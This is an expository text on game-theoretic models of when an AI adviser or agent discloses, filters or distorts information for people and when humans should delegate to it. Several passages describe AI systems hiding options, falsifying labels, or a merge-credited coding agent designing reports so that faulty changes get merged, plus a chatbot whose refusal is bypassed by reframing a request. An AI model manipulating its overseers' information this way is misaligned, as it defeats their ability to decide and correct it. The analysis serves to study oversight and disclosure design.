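The first half of this pattern holds for any single decision of this kind. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information does no harm when β is small enough. In their appendix, they also argue that withholding it is better when β is large enough, provided the information concerns only how much better the best action is than the alternatives. If the information could change which action is best, a sufficiently reliable human should have it.

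The value of β means little without the unit of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. If the flags were worth 2 and 14, the summary would also be better at β = 0.5. For the same reason, for every positive β there is a game in which the AI does best by interfering.

### When the human ignores what the AI's behaviour implies

An AI can also have a reason to hide information from a human who decides as though the AI were not there. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with a small off-switch game. Suppose the human sees the row of the following table, the AI sees the column, and all six states are equally likely. Blocking the action has a payoff of 0.

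| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the exact row, she approves in row 1 and refuses in row 3. She also refuses in row 2, where the average payoff is (2 − 3)/2 = −½. The AI then does best to defer on both columns, and the expected payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

Now suppose she sees only whether the row is 3. The average payoff over rows 1 and 2 is (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = ¼, so she approves in both. The AI can rely on this, so it defers on column A and switches itself off on column B, which raises the payoff to (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

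She refuses in row 2 because she fears the −3 in column B, although an AI that knew she would approve in row 2 would never ask about column B. If she inferred from the AI's request that the column wasn't B, the team would also get 1/2 when she sees the exact row. The loss therefore comes from neglecting what a request implies, as with the warehouse operator, and an AI that controlled her display would have a reason to blur it. More information for the AI still can't hurt, because her behaviour doesn't depend on the AI's policy, so the AI faces an ordinary one-person decision.

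### How much to hide: a simulation with five products

Filtering passes on what the AI knows, but it also removes information the human could have seen. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off in a shopping game with five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product, while the AI sees the second attribute of some of them. The AI hides a fixed number of products, from zero to four, and the human picks one of the rest by Boltzmann choice based on the attribute she sees. The AI does best by hiding the products with the lowest second attribute, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

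The expected payoffs are estimates from 30,000 trials. In the first experiment, the AI knew the second attribute of two products, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did. As she became more reliable, hiding many products wasted too much of her information, and the AI did best by hiding fewer.

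The payoffs at the two extremes follow from the rules of the game without a simulation:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the reliable chooser, hiding one product is best, but it gains only 0.02 over hiding nothing.

The second experiment varied how many second attributes the AI could see, from none to all five. When it saw none, every product it hid lowered the payoff, in line with the theorem for an AI without private information. The more attributes the AI could see, the more it gained from hiding products, up to a limit. By the same arithmetic, an AI that sees all five should hide two or three products from a perfectly reliable chooser, for a payoff of about 1.42. If it could instead tell her the five numbers and she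 added them to her own, she would get about 1.48. She would get 1.33 on her own, so hiding products adds a little more than half as much as full sharing would.

Emmons and colleagues didn't test other games or real people, and their simulation doesn't cover hiding things to learn preferences. The simulated human never wonders why a product is missing. The AI also can't vary how many products it hides based on how many bad ones it sees. If it could, it might gain more from hiding than these results suggest.

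### Telling help from manipulation

All of this assumes that the AI and the human have the same goal. A person shown a list with seven entries missing cannot check whether this is true. An AI that hides incompatible versions and one that hides a competitor's products both produce a short list, and in both cases the person picks what the AI intended. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. They conclude that not all interference is bad, and that real assistants may interfere for both good and bad reasons. They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let the user override it.

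How well this would work depends on why the AI interferes. For the CUDA list, disclosure has almost no downside. A line such as "four incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, leaves the payoff at 1 and corrects the false belief that those versions are unavailable. The user can also check the claim by trying a hidden version and seeing whether it fails.

If the AI disclosed that the disguised node's GPU label was false, she would go back to choosing by brand and the AI would learn nothing. A general warning that labels may be false would keep her beliefs calibrated, but if the four possible pairs of nodes are equally likely, half the GPU labels she sees would be false. Few people would accept this from a tool they rely on, and asking her directly has a higher payoff if the question takes little time. The second motive is therefore the weakest excuse for interference in practice.

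An override does little harm when people choose well. A user who opens the full manual at β = 1 loses 0.07, and a reliable shopper who asks to see the one hidden product loses 0.02. The random shopper loses the most. Her payoff falls from 1.21 to 1.00 if she brings back all four hidden products. But an override can help if the AI underestimates the person it works for. If it hides four products from someone who chooses perfectly, an override restores her payoff from 1.21 to 1.33.

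## Advice or delegation when the AI and the human want different things

In the login example, the supervisor can't trust clean reports from an agent that gets credit for every merged change, so she gets 4.2, the same as she would alone. If she hands the decision to the agent, it merges everything and she gets 3.8. She and the agent disagree in only one case in ten, when a routine release contains a fault, but that case is bad enough to make the agent's knowledge useless to her.

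Many conflicts of interest are milder than this. An AI that advises customers on how much computing capacity to buy may work for the provider, which earns more when customers buy more. The provider still doesn't want them to buy ten times too much, because they would leave. Economists analyze such conflicts using the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which a better-informed adviser sends a message to someone else, who acts on it.

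### Why a biased adviser's reports become vague

In the simplest version, the state ω is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the AI sees it. The AI sends a cheap-talk message, and the human chooses a number a. Their losses are

Human's loss = (a − ω)²

AI's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The human wants a to equal ω, while the AI wants a to equal ω + b. The bias b is constant, and both know it.

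If b is 0.1 and the human believes exact reports, an AI that sees 0.5 reports 0.6. If she learns to subtract 0.1, the AI reports 0.7, and so on. No code that reveals the exact state can last, because the AI can always send the message for a slightly higher state.

It can still say credibly which of a few intervals the state lies in. The human responds with the midpoint of that interval. Take two neighbouring intervals that meet at t, the lower with length ℓ and the upper with length ℓ′. An AI that sees exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would want to move the boundary. Its ideal action, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2:

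t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. High reports are vaguer than low ones because the AI has an incentive to exaggerate upwards. At b = 0.1, the range divides into two intervals, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The human chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and an AI that sees 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices. A third interval would not fit, because the second and third intervals would have to be longer than the first by 0.4 and 0.8, and those differences alone add up to more than the total range of 1.

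In general, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the human learns nothing from the message. She may also learn less than the bias allows, because there is always an equilibrium in which she ignores every message.

### When the human does better to let the AI decide

If the human knows only that the state lies in an interval of length ℓ, her expected squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so her expected loss when the AI only advises is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all intervals. At b = 0.1 this is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. With no information, her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the AI decides, it chooses ω + b, and she loses b² = 0.010. This assumes that the AI can choose numbers above 1.

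| Bias b | Intervals | Loss with the best advice | Loss if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved that delegating to a better-informed agent beats communicating with it unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In this version the proof is short. Because the lengths grow in steps of 4b, the loss from advice with N intervals is

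1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

With two or more intervals, the second term is at least b², which is the human's whole loss from delegating. Informative advice is therefore always worse for her than delegation. Once b reaches 0.25, advice conveys nothing, and she loses 1/12 by keeping the decision. Delegation stays better until b² = 1/12, or b ≈ 0.289.

That number is also the standard deviation of the state, so in this model the human should let the AI decide if its bias is smaller than the typical error she would make without the AI.

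She can also let the AI decide but forbid any choice above a cap. The same calculus gives a best cap of 1 − b and a loss of b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 0.5. At b = 0.3 the loss is 0.054, compared with 0.090 under full delegation and 0.083 if she keeps the decision. Delegating with a cap beats keeping the decision until b reaches 0.5, so a bias of 0.29 is no reason to take away all of the AI's discretion. A veto is less useful than a cap. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes passing the message through an intermediary with the opposite bias, which also beats delegation for some levels of conflict.

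The crossover is a poor guide to real AI systems, partly because nobody knows their bias. If b is uncertain and unrelated to the state, delegating loses the human the average of b², and rare large biases dominate that average. An AI that is unbiased 99 times in 100 and has a bias of 3 the other time loses the human 0.09 on average, more than she would lose with no AI. The model also leaves out anything the human knows that the AI doesn't. In the login example, the supervisor knows about the deadline, and an agent that decides alone can't use that knowledge.

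The conflict in the login example also depends on what the agent has found. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that Dessein's ranking can then hold or reverse. They tested such a case in the laboratory, with people playing both a manager and a better-informed worker who face three projects. In three of four possible states, the two prefer the same project. In the fourth, projects A, B and C pay the manager 120, 80 and 10 and the worker 10, 80 and 120. If this fourth state has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, a worker who is free to choose any project earns the manager 60 on average. Forbidding C raises this to 70, and allowing only A gives 64.

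As theory predicts, managers who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But the choice between delegating and listening showed no significant trend, and managers often kept authority. Keeping it did less harm than it might seem, because workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their reports only when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers who take messages at face value may be enough to make this way of reporting worthwhile for strategic workers too.

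### What language models do as biased advisers

Language models reveal even more. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight of them in the adviser's role, told them the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. Unless prompted, the models almost never sent intervals and instead announced the state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is full revelation, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

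With an adviser like this, Dessein's ranking reverses for a human who knows b. She can subtract b from the adviser's number and lose nothing, whereas delegating would give her a loss of b². If she uses the number without correcting it, she chooses ω + b, the same result as delegating.

It is doubtful how far she can rely on this. The four stronger models have at least some of the ability, since they could often name the correct intervals once told how many there were. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of messages. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program fitted to the models' own messages, and with such a receiver an adviser loses less by revealing everything than by being vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the results don't show what the models would do when being vague would benefit the adviser.

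### What commitment changes

Vagueness hurts the AI as well. At b = 0.1, its expected loss from the two-interval equilibrium is 0.031 + 0.010 = 0.041. If it always reported the exact state and the human believed it, the AI would lose only 0.010. Cheap talk can't achieve this, because once the AI has seen the state it wants to exaggerate. The AI can solve this problem by committing to a disclosure rule and announcing it before observing the state. With squared losses, it would choose to reveal everything, and the human's loss would be zero, which is better for her than delegation.

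Commitment isn't always so good for the human. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full outcome. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 per cent of the time if the investigation always reveals the truth.

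The prosecutor's best investigation has two possible results. Every guilty defendant gets the result "guilty", and so do 3/7 of the innocent ones. "Guilty" therefore comes up with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and in this model she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than if she acquitted everyone, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the information.

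The coding agent that gets credit for merges could do the same. On a routine release, the supervisor gains 4 from merging a fault-free change and loses 20 from merging a faulty one, so she merges if the risk of a fault is at most 1/6. One change in five is faulty, so without information from the agent she rejects them all. But suppose the agent commits to flagging only a fifth of the faulty changes and reporting every other change as clean. The risk after a clean report is then 0.16/0.96 = 1/6, so she merges 96 per cent of routine changes. Her average payoff is 0.8 × 4 − 0.16 × 20 = 0, the same as if she rejected them all.

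If she sets the rule instead, she demands a warning about every fault, and her payoff over all releases rises to 5.8. How much commitment benefits the human therefore depends on who sets the rule.

### Fixing and checking a disclosure rule

Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat language models as cheap talkers because a model writes its message after seeing the input and can't commit to a disclosure policy that outsiders can verify. An instruction such as "always report faults" is more like a promise than a binding commitment.

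However, a company can have some test results go straight to the supervisor, so the agent can't hide them. This puts the agent in the prosecutor's position. If it chooses which tests to run, it can still choose ones that rarely find anything. The company therefore has to control which tests are run as well as how the results are reported.

Proof can also replace commitment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which the sender may withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the agent can attach proof whenever a change is sound. If the supervisor rejects every routine change without proof, the agent will attach it whenever it exists, and she gets 5.8 without having to trust anyone. This works only if proof is available for every sound change and she knows that it is.

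Where neither is possible, an imperfect rule may still be useful. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a report follows the announced rule only with some probability, and otherwise contains whatever the sender likes. The reader can't tell which has happened. Let x be the probability that the coding agent follows a rule of full disclosure. If it doesn't, it reports every change as clean. A supervisor who merges routine changes after clean reports then gets

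0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × (1 − x) × 20 = 4x − 0.8

This beats rejecting everything if x is above 0.2, and at x = 0.9 she gets 2.8 of the 3.2 that a perfect rule would give her. But if a faulty merge lost 200 instead of 20, she would need x to be above 0.92.

The developer can estimate x by planting faults and counting how many the agent warns about. If the agent warns about all 300 planted faults, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred faults of that kind. The estimate holds only for the version of the agent tested, and it is worthless if the agent can tell planted faults from real ones.

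### Trusting an AI with everything, or with one kind of decision

In the squared-loss model, the human should delegate at b = 0.1 even though she disagrees with every choice the AI makes. For example, when it picks 0.6, she would prefer 0.5. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains how this kind of delegation differs from trusting an AI with every decision.

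They say that the human values the AI if, for every set of options, she expects at least as much from the AI's choice as from any option she could pick herself. She totally trusts the AI if, for every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. In words, learning that the AI expects at least t would make her expect at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues use a theorem by Dorst and others from 2021, which says that when the two share the same payoffs, she values the AI if and only if she totally trusts it.

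The requirement is stricter if the human and the AI may have different payoffs. Whenever the human would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer it too. The proof assumes that the AI knows what it believes and wants, and that the range of possible decisions is very rich.

An example shows why that range matters. The human thinks rain is as likely as not. The AI shares her payoffs and will forecast either a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of rain. She believes its forecasts are far too timid, and that rain is certain when it forecasts 60 and impossible when it forecasts 40. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price x. If x is 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by deciding herself. The AI would buy only when it forecasts 60, which she expects half the time, and she would then gain 0.5, so delegating is worth 0.25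 to her. If x is 0.9, the AI never buys, even on rainy days when she would want it to, but she wouldn't have bought on her own forecast either. Delegating is at least as good as deciding alone at every price.

Suppose she can also sell such a ticket for 0.9, but the sale is void unless the AI's forecast is 60 per cent (this example is not in the paper). When the AI forecasts 60 per cent, it expects to gain 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 by selling, so it sells. But she is certain of rain whenever the AI gives that forecast, so she expects to lose 0.1. She can safely delegate purchases of rain tickets to this AI, but not every decision about rain.

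Misalignment can also use up the benefit of better information. Herrmann and colleagues describe a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice would open it, for an average of 2. Bob can first rule out one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth 14/6, or about 2.33. But Bob values an open box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal odds. In the first case he always opens it, and in the second he is too cautious. Alice's average falls to 23/12, about 1.92, so she should decide herself. (The paper's score for Bob leaves out two of his correct decisions, but its conclusion is the same.)

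An AI may also have access to better opportunities, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In another of their examples, Alice can choose from three kinds of box and averages 0.67. Bob makes decisions exactly as she does but can choose from two more kinds, and he averages 1.9. Alice would gain from hiring him at any fee below 1.23. Reach can also be a danger, because a more capable agent may also have much worse options.

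### How authority changes the human's effort

The discussion so far assumes that the human's knowledge is the same whoever decides, but she may stop gathering information if the AI has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this in a model with a firm, an employee and an AI. The AI has the same goal as the firm, while the employee has interests of his own.

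The firm's favourite project gives the firm a payoff of 1 and the employee β. The employee's favourite gives him 1 and the firm α. At first, neither the AI nor the employee knows which project is which. The AI finds out with probability E, and the employee finds out with probability e, which is his effort. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they know which project it is, and otherwise follows the other's suggestion.

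If the employee has authority, finding out gets him 1 instead of the βE he could expect from the AI's suggestions. If the AI has authority, his knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing, so finding out is worth 1 − E. Let effort cost him e²/2, which means that he sets e equal to this gain. With α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and E = 0.6, the firm gets:

| Arrangement | Employee's effort | Firm's expected payoff |
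|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.80 |
| AI advises, employee decides | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 |
| AI decides, employee advises | 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.73 |

If the employee kept his effort at 0.7 when the AI took over, the firm would get 0.82, the highest figure. But he reduces his effort, so AI authority ranks last. In this example, the firm does better with an AI in authority than with no AI only if the AI knows the answer more than 75 per cent of the time. If the AI knows it 90 per cent of the time, the firm gets 0.91 and should let the AI decide.

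These figures come directly from the payoffs in Athey and colleagues' model. The paper's shortcut for this effort cost implies that the AI should have authority here, but the direct calculation doesn't support that. The comparison with no AI assumes that an employee who works alone tries hard enough to be certain.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may want an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, so that he keeps doing his own search. If β fell to 0.2 and nothing else changed, an employee with authority would raise his effort to 0.88, and the firm's payoff would rise from 0.74 to 0.78.

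Leaving the human formally in charge may not preserve this effort. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

### People who misjudge the AI's bias

All of these rules need an estimate of how far the AI's aims differ from the human's, and recent experiments suggest that people estimate this badly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people projected human preferences, and their own in particular, onto a generative AI. In its model of delegation, a user can attend to a problem herself or leave it to the AI, and such misperceptions distort her choice. Some problems in the model can be so hard to understand that the AI's choices are much more accurate than hers despite its bias.

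In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between an AI agent that worked from data on their choices and one that worked from their written instructions. About 82 per cent delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the agent with written instructions had, on average, mistakenly expected it to do better than the other agent, which in fact outperformed it.

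In the squared-loss model, a human who believes that b is 0.1 when it is really 0.3 delegates and expects to lose 0.010. She instead loses 0.090, slightly more than the 0.083 she would have lost by ignoring the AI. If she believes that b is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, she keeps the decision and dismisses the AI's advice as worthless. She then loses 0.083, whereas she would have lost 0.010 by delegating.

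## Disclosure when several people act on what the AI reveals

A person who decides alone can ignore information she has no use for, so accurate information can't hurt her if she reasons well. It can hurt her when someone else also acts. He may act differently because he knows she is informed, and his reaction can hurt her more than the information helps her. This can't happen in a team whose members share a common payoff and use the best joint policies, but people who share an AI often want different things.

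Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give a small example with a defender and an attacker. The state is A or B with equal probability, and neither player sees it. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and at the same moment the attacker plays left or right. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
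|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Wrong guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an AI, half of the defender's guesses are wrong, so guessing gives her −4 on average if the attacker plays left and −3 if he plays right. She declines to guess, he plays right, and she gets 3. An AI that shares her goal, sees the state and can tell her privately will always do so, because a correct guess gives her 1 more than no guess whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out, so he plays left, and she gets 2 instead of 3.

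### The information and the reaction to it

If the attacker did not know about the AI, he would still play right, and the defender would get 4. The information itself is worth 1 to her, but the attacker's reaction lowers her payoff by 2.

Neyman argues that the value of information should be measured within one larger game, in which the players have incomplete information about each other, rather than by comparing the equilibria of two different games. In that larger game, a player who alone learns more can't end up worse off. In the example, the AI's information adds 1 to the defender's payoff whichever way the attacker plays. If he thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that she has the AI, he plays right, and she gets 4 with it and 3 without. If he thinks it more likely than that, he plays left, and she gets 2 with it and 1 without. But a company can't sell an AI to the public and also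 hide that it exists, so the payoff to defenders as a group may still fall from 3 to 2.

In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study such games from the informed party's side. Their "maven" knows something relevant to a game but does not play in it. They define the inducible set as all the outcomes that the maven can make the unique equilibrium by passing on information, and they use this set to calculate what the information is worth.

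In the example, the defender gets 3 if the maven tells nobody and 2 if the maven always tells her. A maven who can commit to a rule can get her more than 3 by leaving the attacker unsure whether she knows the state. Suppose the maven tells her the state 40 per cent of the time and the attacker can't see when. The attacker then gets 0.6 from playing right and 0.4 from playing left, so he plays right, and the defender gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 on average. The AI in the example can't commit to a rule, and once it has seen the state, the defender always does better if it tells her.

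In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) give examples of other conflicts in which information benefits all players, only the one who receives it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody. The one exception they find is zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, and it holds only under certain conditions. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel likewise contrast general games, where more information can hurt every player, with teams. In an example from *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), the harm comes from a change in the order of events, because the player who now moves first chooses a different move, knowing that the other player will see it.

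### A firm's AI between two managers

Colleagues rarely attack each other, but their interests may still differ enough for information to do harm. Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, model an AI that shares its firm's goal and passes information between two workers, such as two regional managers who have to adjust their operating plans. Each manager knows two things that nobody else does:

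- whether conditions in her region call for more activity (X = +1) or less (X = −1), which are equally likely;
- whether she is keen (T = +1) and wants a larger adjustment than headquarters does, or cautious (T = −1) and wants a smaller one.

Only the AI knows θ, which measures how large an adjustment the project as a whole requires. With the model's two scaling constants set to 1, the firm wants manager i's action to be Hᵢ = θXᵢ, while she wants it to be Dᵢ = (θ + Tᵢ)Xᵢ. Both also want the two plans to match. If the managers choose actions a₁ and a₂, the losses are

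Manager i's loss = (1 − γ)(aᵢ − Dᵢ)² + γ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²

Firm's loss = ½(1 − γ)[(a₁ − H₁)² + (a₂ − H₂)²] + γ(a₁ − a₂)²

where j is the other manager and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on coordination.

The firm first commits the AI to a rule for what it will announce about θ. The AI makes its announcement to both managers, each manager sends a cheap-talk report, and the AI forwards both reports unchanged. Then the managers act at the same time.

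### Why full disclosure makes managers exaggerate

A manager who believes that her colleague's target is D adds γ/(1 + γ) times D to her own action, so that the two plans fit together better. At γ = 0.2, she adds one sixth of D. The colleague would prefer her to add all of D, so he has a reason to overstate his target.

Suppose the AI has announced that θ is 1.3, and a cautious manager whose region needs more activity wants an action of 0.3. If he says so, his colleague moves by 0.05. If he claims to be keen, which would mean a target of 2.3, she moves by 0.38. He exaggerates because 0.38 is closer to 0.3. At θ = 1.1 he wants 0.1. She would move by about 0.02 if he told the truth and by 0.35 if he exaggerated, so he does better to be honest. He switches from honesty to exaggeration at θ = 1 + γ, which is 1.2 here.

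Once the AI announces a θ above 1.2, every manager claims to be keen, so her colleague learns nothing from the claim. Managers report local conditions honestly as long as θ is at least 1, because lying about X would push their colleagues in the wrong direction.

The managers are honest about their preferences unless they expect θ to be above 1.2. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.01 and 1.35. If the AI announces nothing, the managers act on the average, 1.18, so they are always honest. Under full disclosure, they stop being honest whenever θ is above 1.2, which is 44 per cent of the time.

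### How much the firm should disclose

Whether the firm minds losing these reports depends on γ. A manager who knows her colleague's preferences can predict his action better, but she also shifts her own action towards a bias that the firm doesn't share. Sinchaisri and Wang prove that the first effect is larger for the firm if γ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the second if γ is above it. When θ is always at least 1, so that both kinds of manager agree with the firm on the direction, the firm's best rule is therefore:

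- If γ is 0.41 or more, disclose θ fully. The managers then report only their local conditions, and the firm and both managers all do better than under direct exchange, in which the managers talk to each other without hearing anything about θ.
- If γ is lower and θ can fall on either side of 1 + γ, announce only a range when θ is close to 1 + γ, and the exact figure otherwise.
- If γ is lower but θ always falls on the same side of 1 + γ, disclose θ fully, because blurring it would not gain any honest reports.

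In the example with γ = 0.2, if managers are as likely to be keen as cautious, the best range runs from about 1.10 to 1.30. Its average is 1.2, just low enough for honest reports. A cautious manager is then indifferent between honesty and exaggeration, but lowering the range slightly makes him prefer honesty.

The table compares three rules with direct exchange. Sinchaisri and Wang give the figures in the second row, and the other two rows follow from their formulas.

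| What the AI announces | Change in the firm's loss | Change in each manager's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the exact θ | −0.01% | +4.3% |
| Only the range if θ is between 1.10 and 1.30 | −0.24% | +0.86% |
| Only the range if θ is between 1.06 and 1.34 | −0.21% | 0 |

The managers do worse under the firm's preferred rule because they value being accommodated more than the firm does. If both had to agree to use the AI before learning their local conditions and preferences, the firm would need to widen the range until they were no worse off than under direct exchange (last row). This would reduce the firm's gain by only about a seventh.

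The firm gains little from blurring the information instead of disclosing it fully. For θ between 1 and 2 and γ = 0.3, full disclosure lowers its loss by about 3.3 per cent compared with direct exchange, and the best range lowers it by only a further 0.07 per cent.

The choice of disclosure rule matters more if θ can be below 1, because a cautious manager may then want to move in the opposite direction from the firm. In that case, strong coordination is no longer a reason for full disclosure. For θ between 0 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the best rule Sinchaisri and Wang found in a numerical search lowers the firm's loss by about 4.9 per cent and raises the managers' loss by about 3.7 per cent, compared with full disclosure.

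All these results assume that when several equilibria are possible, the managers play the one that is best for the firm. Ignoring each other's reports entirely would also be an equilibrium.

### Asking first and telling later

The AI can also wait until the managers have reported. Suppose θ is between 0 and 2, keen and cautious managers are equally common, and the AI will announce only whether θ is below or above 1. The average θ is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

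If the AI announces "lower half" before the managers report, a cautious manager's target is (0.5 − 1)X = −0.5X. He wants to move against his local conditions and wants his colleague to do the same, so he lies about X.

If he has to report before the announcement, he doesn't know which half it will be. In the upper half, his target is +0.5X and he wants his colleague to know the truth. She will also respond three times as strongly to his report there, because she scales her response by the announced average. Weighting his target by her response in each half gives

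½ × 1.5 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This is positive, so he tells the truth. In general, if M is the average θ after the announcement, cautious managers are honest when the expected value of M² is at least the expected value of M. Here these values are 1.25 and 1.

Among arrangements of this kind in which managers report their local conditions honestly, both the firm and the managers do best when the AI announces the exact θ after the reports are in. An assistant might therefore ask each manager about her region before showing her the headquarters forecast. Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human go-between with the same information and power to commit could follow any of their disclosure rules.

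Repeated work can also encourage managers to report honestly. If a cautious manager claims to be keen, his colleague will also respond too strongly in later periods. With two periods, γ = 0.2 and θ between 1.01 and 1.25, averaging 1.13, full disclosure in both periods is best for the firm if the managers weight the second period at least 71 per cent as much as the first. In a single period, the firm should blur some values of θ. But if the average were above 1.2, a manager who cared about the future would have more reason to exaggerate, because he would also want a stronger response later.

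### Public advice to a defender and an attacker

Unlike the firm's AI, a public chatbot often doesn't know whom it is talking to. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked what a hostile coworker might say to them, so that they could prepare, it listed tactics with sample phrases. Someone who wants to make a coworker unhappy can therefore get the tactics by asking the second question.

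To find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid this, Mattsson and colleagues model the conflict as a zero-sum game too complex for the players to solve. Each side's best strategy may be a random mixture of moves. The AI can calculate these mixtures but doesn't know who is asking, so both players can read its advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that if the AI always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy, the attacker can always find his. Her best mixture reveals which of his moves are worth using, and he can then work out how often to use each one by solving linear equations. The proof covers almost all zero-sum games, provided the attacker can solve these equations and any problem the defender can solve.

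The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can calculate, not by what the defender loses. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best strategy guarantees her a minimum average payoff even if the attacker knows that strategy. If both read the advice and she follows it, she gives up only the chance to profit from his mistakes. The advice is more dangerous when only the attacker asks for it.

A second model deals with facts instead of calculations. Two players, one of them the defender, each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets ½. With no information, both average ½. If the AI told only the defender where to look, she would average ¾. If it tells both players, they both search the right place, and she gets ½.

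Selective disclosure can sometimes avoid this. Suppose there are four equally likely states and each player has two moves. Only the defender's move matters in states A and B, and only the attacker's matters in C and D. The player whose move matters wins 1 by choosing correctly, and otherwise the other player wins 1. Without information, the defender averages ½. Full disclosure also gives her ½, because she always wins in A and B and the attacker always wins in C and D. But if the AI names the state when it is A or B, and says only "C or D" otherwise, she always wins in A and B and wins half the time in C and D, which averages ¾. The AI doesn't need to commit to this rule, since naming C or D would only help the attacker.

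### When silence gives the answer away

In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the AI's inability to commit is what harms the defender. She is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI sees which and can prove it publicly, and the attacker then chooses among three options. Her payoff again comes first:

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
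| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 from a major attack, (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 from a minor one and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 from not attacking. So he launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

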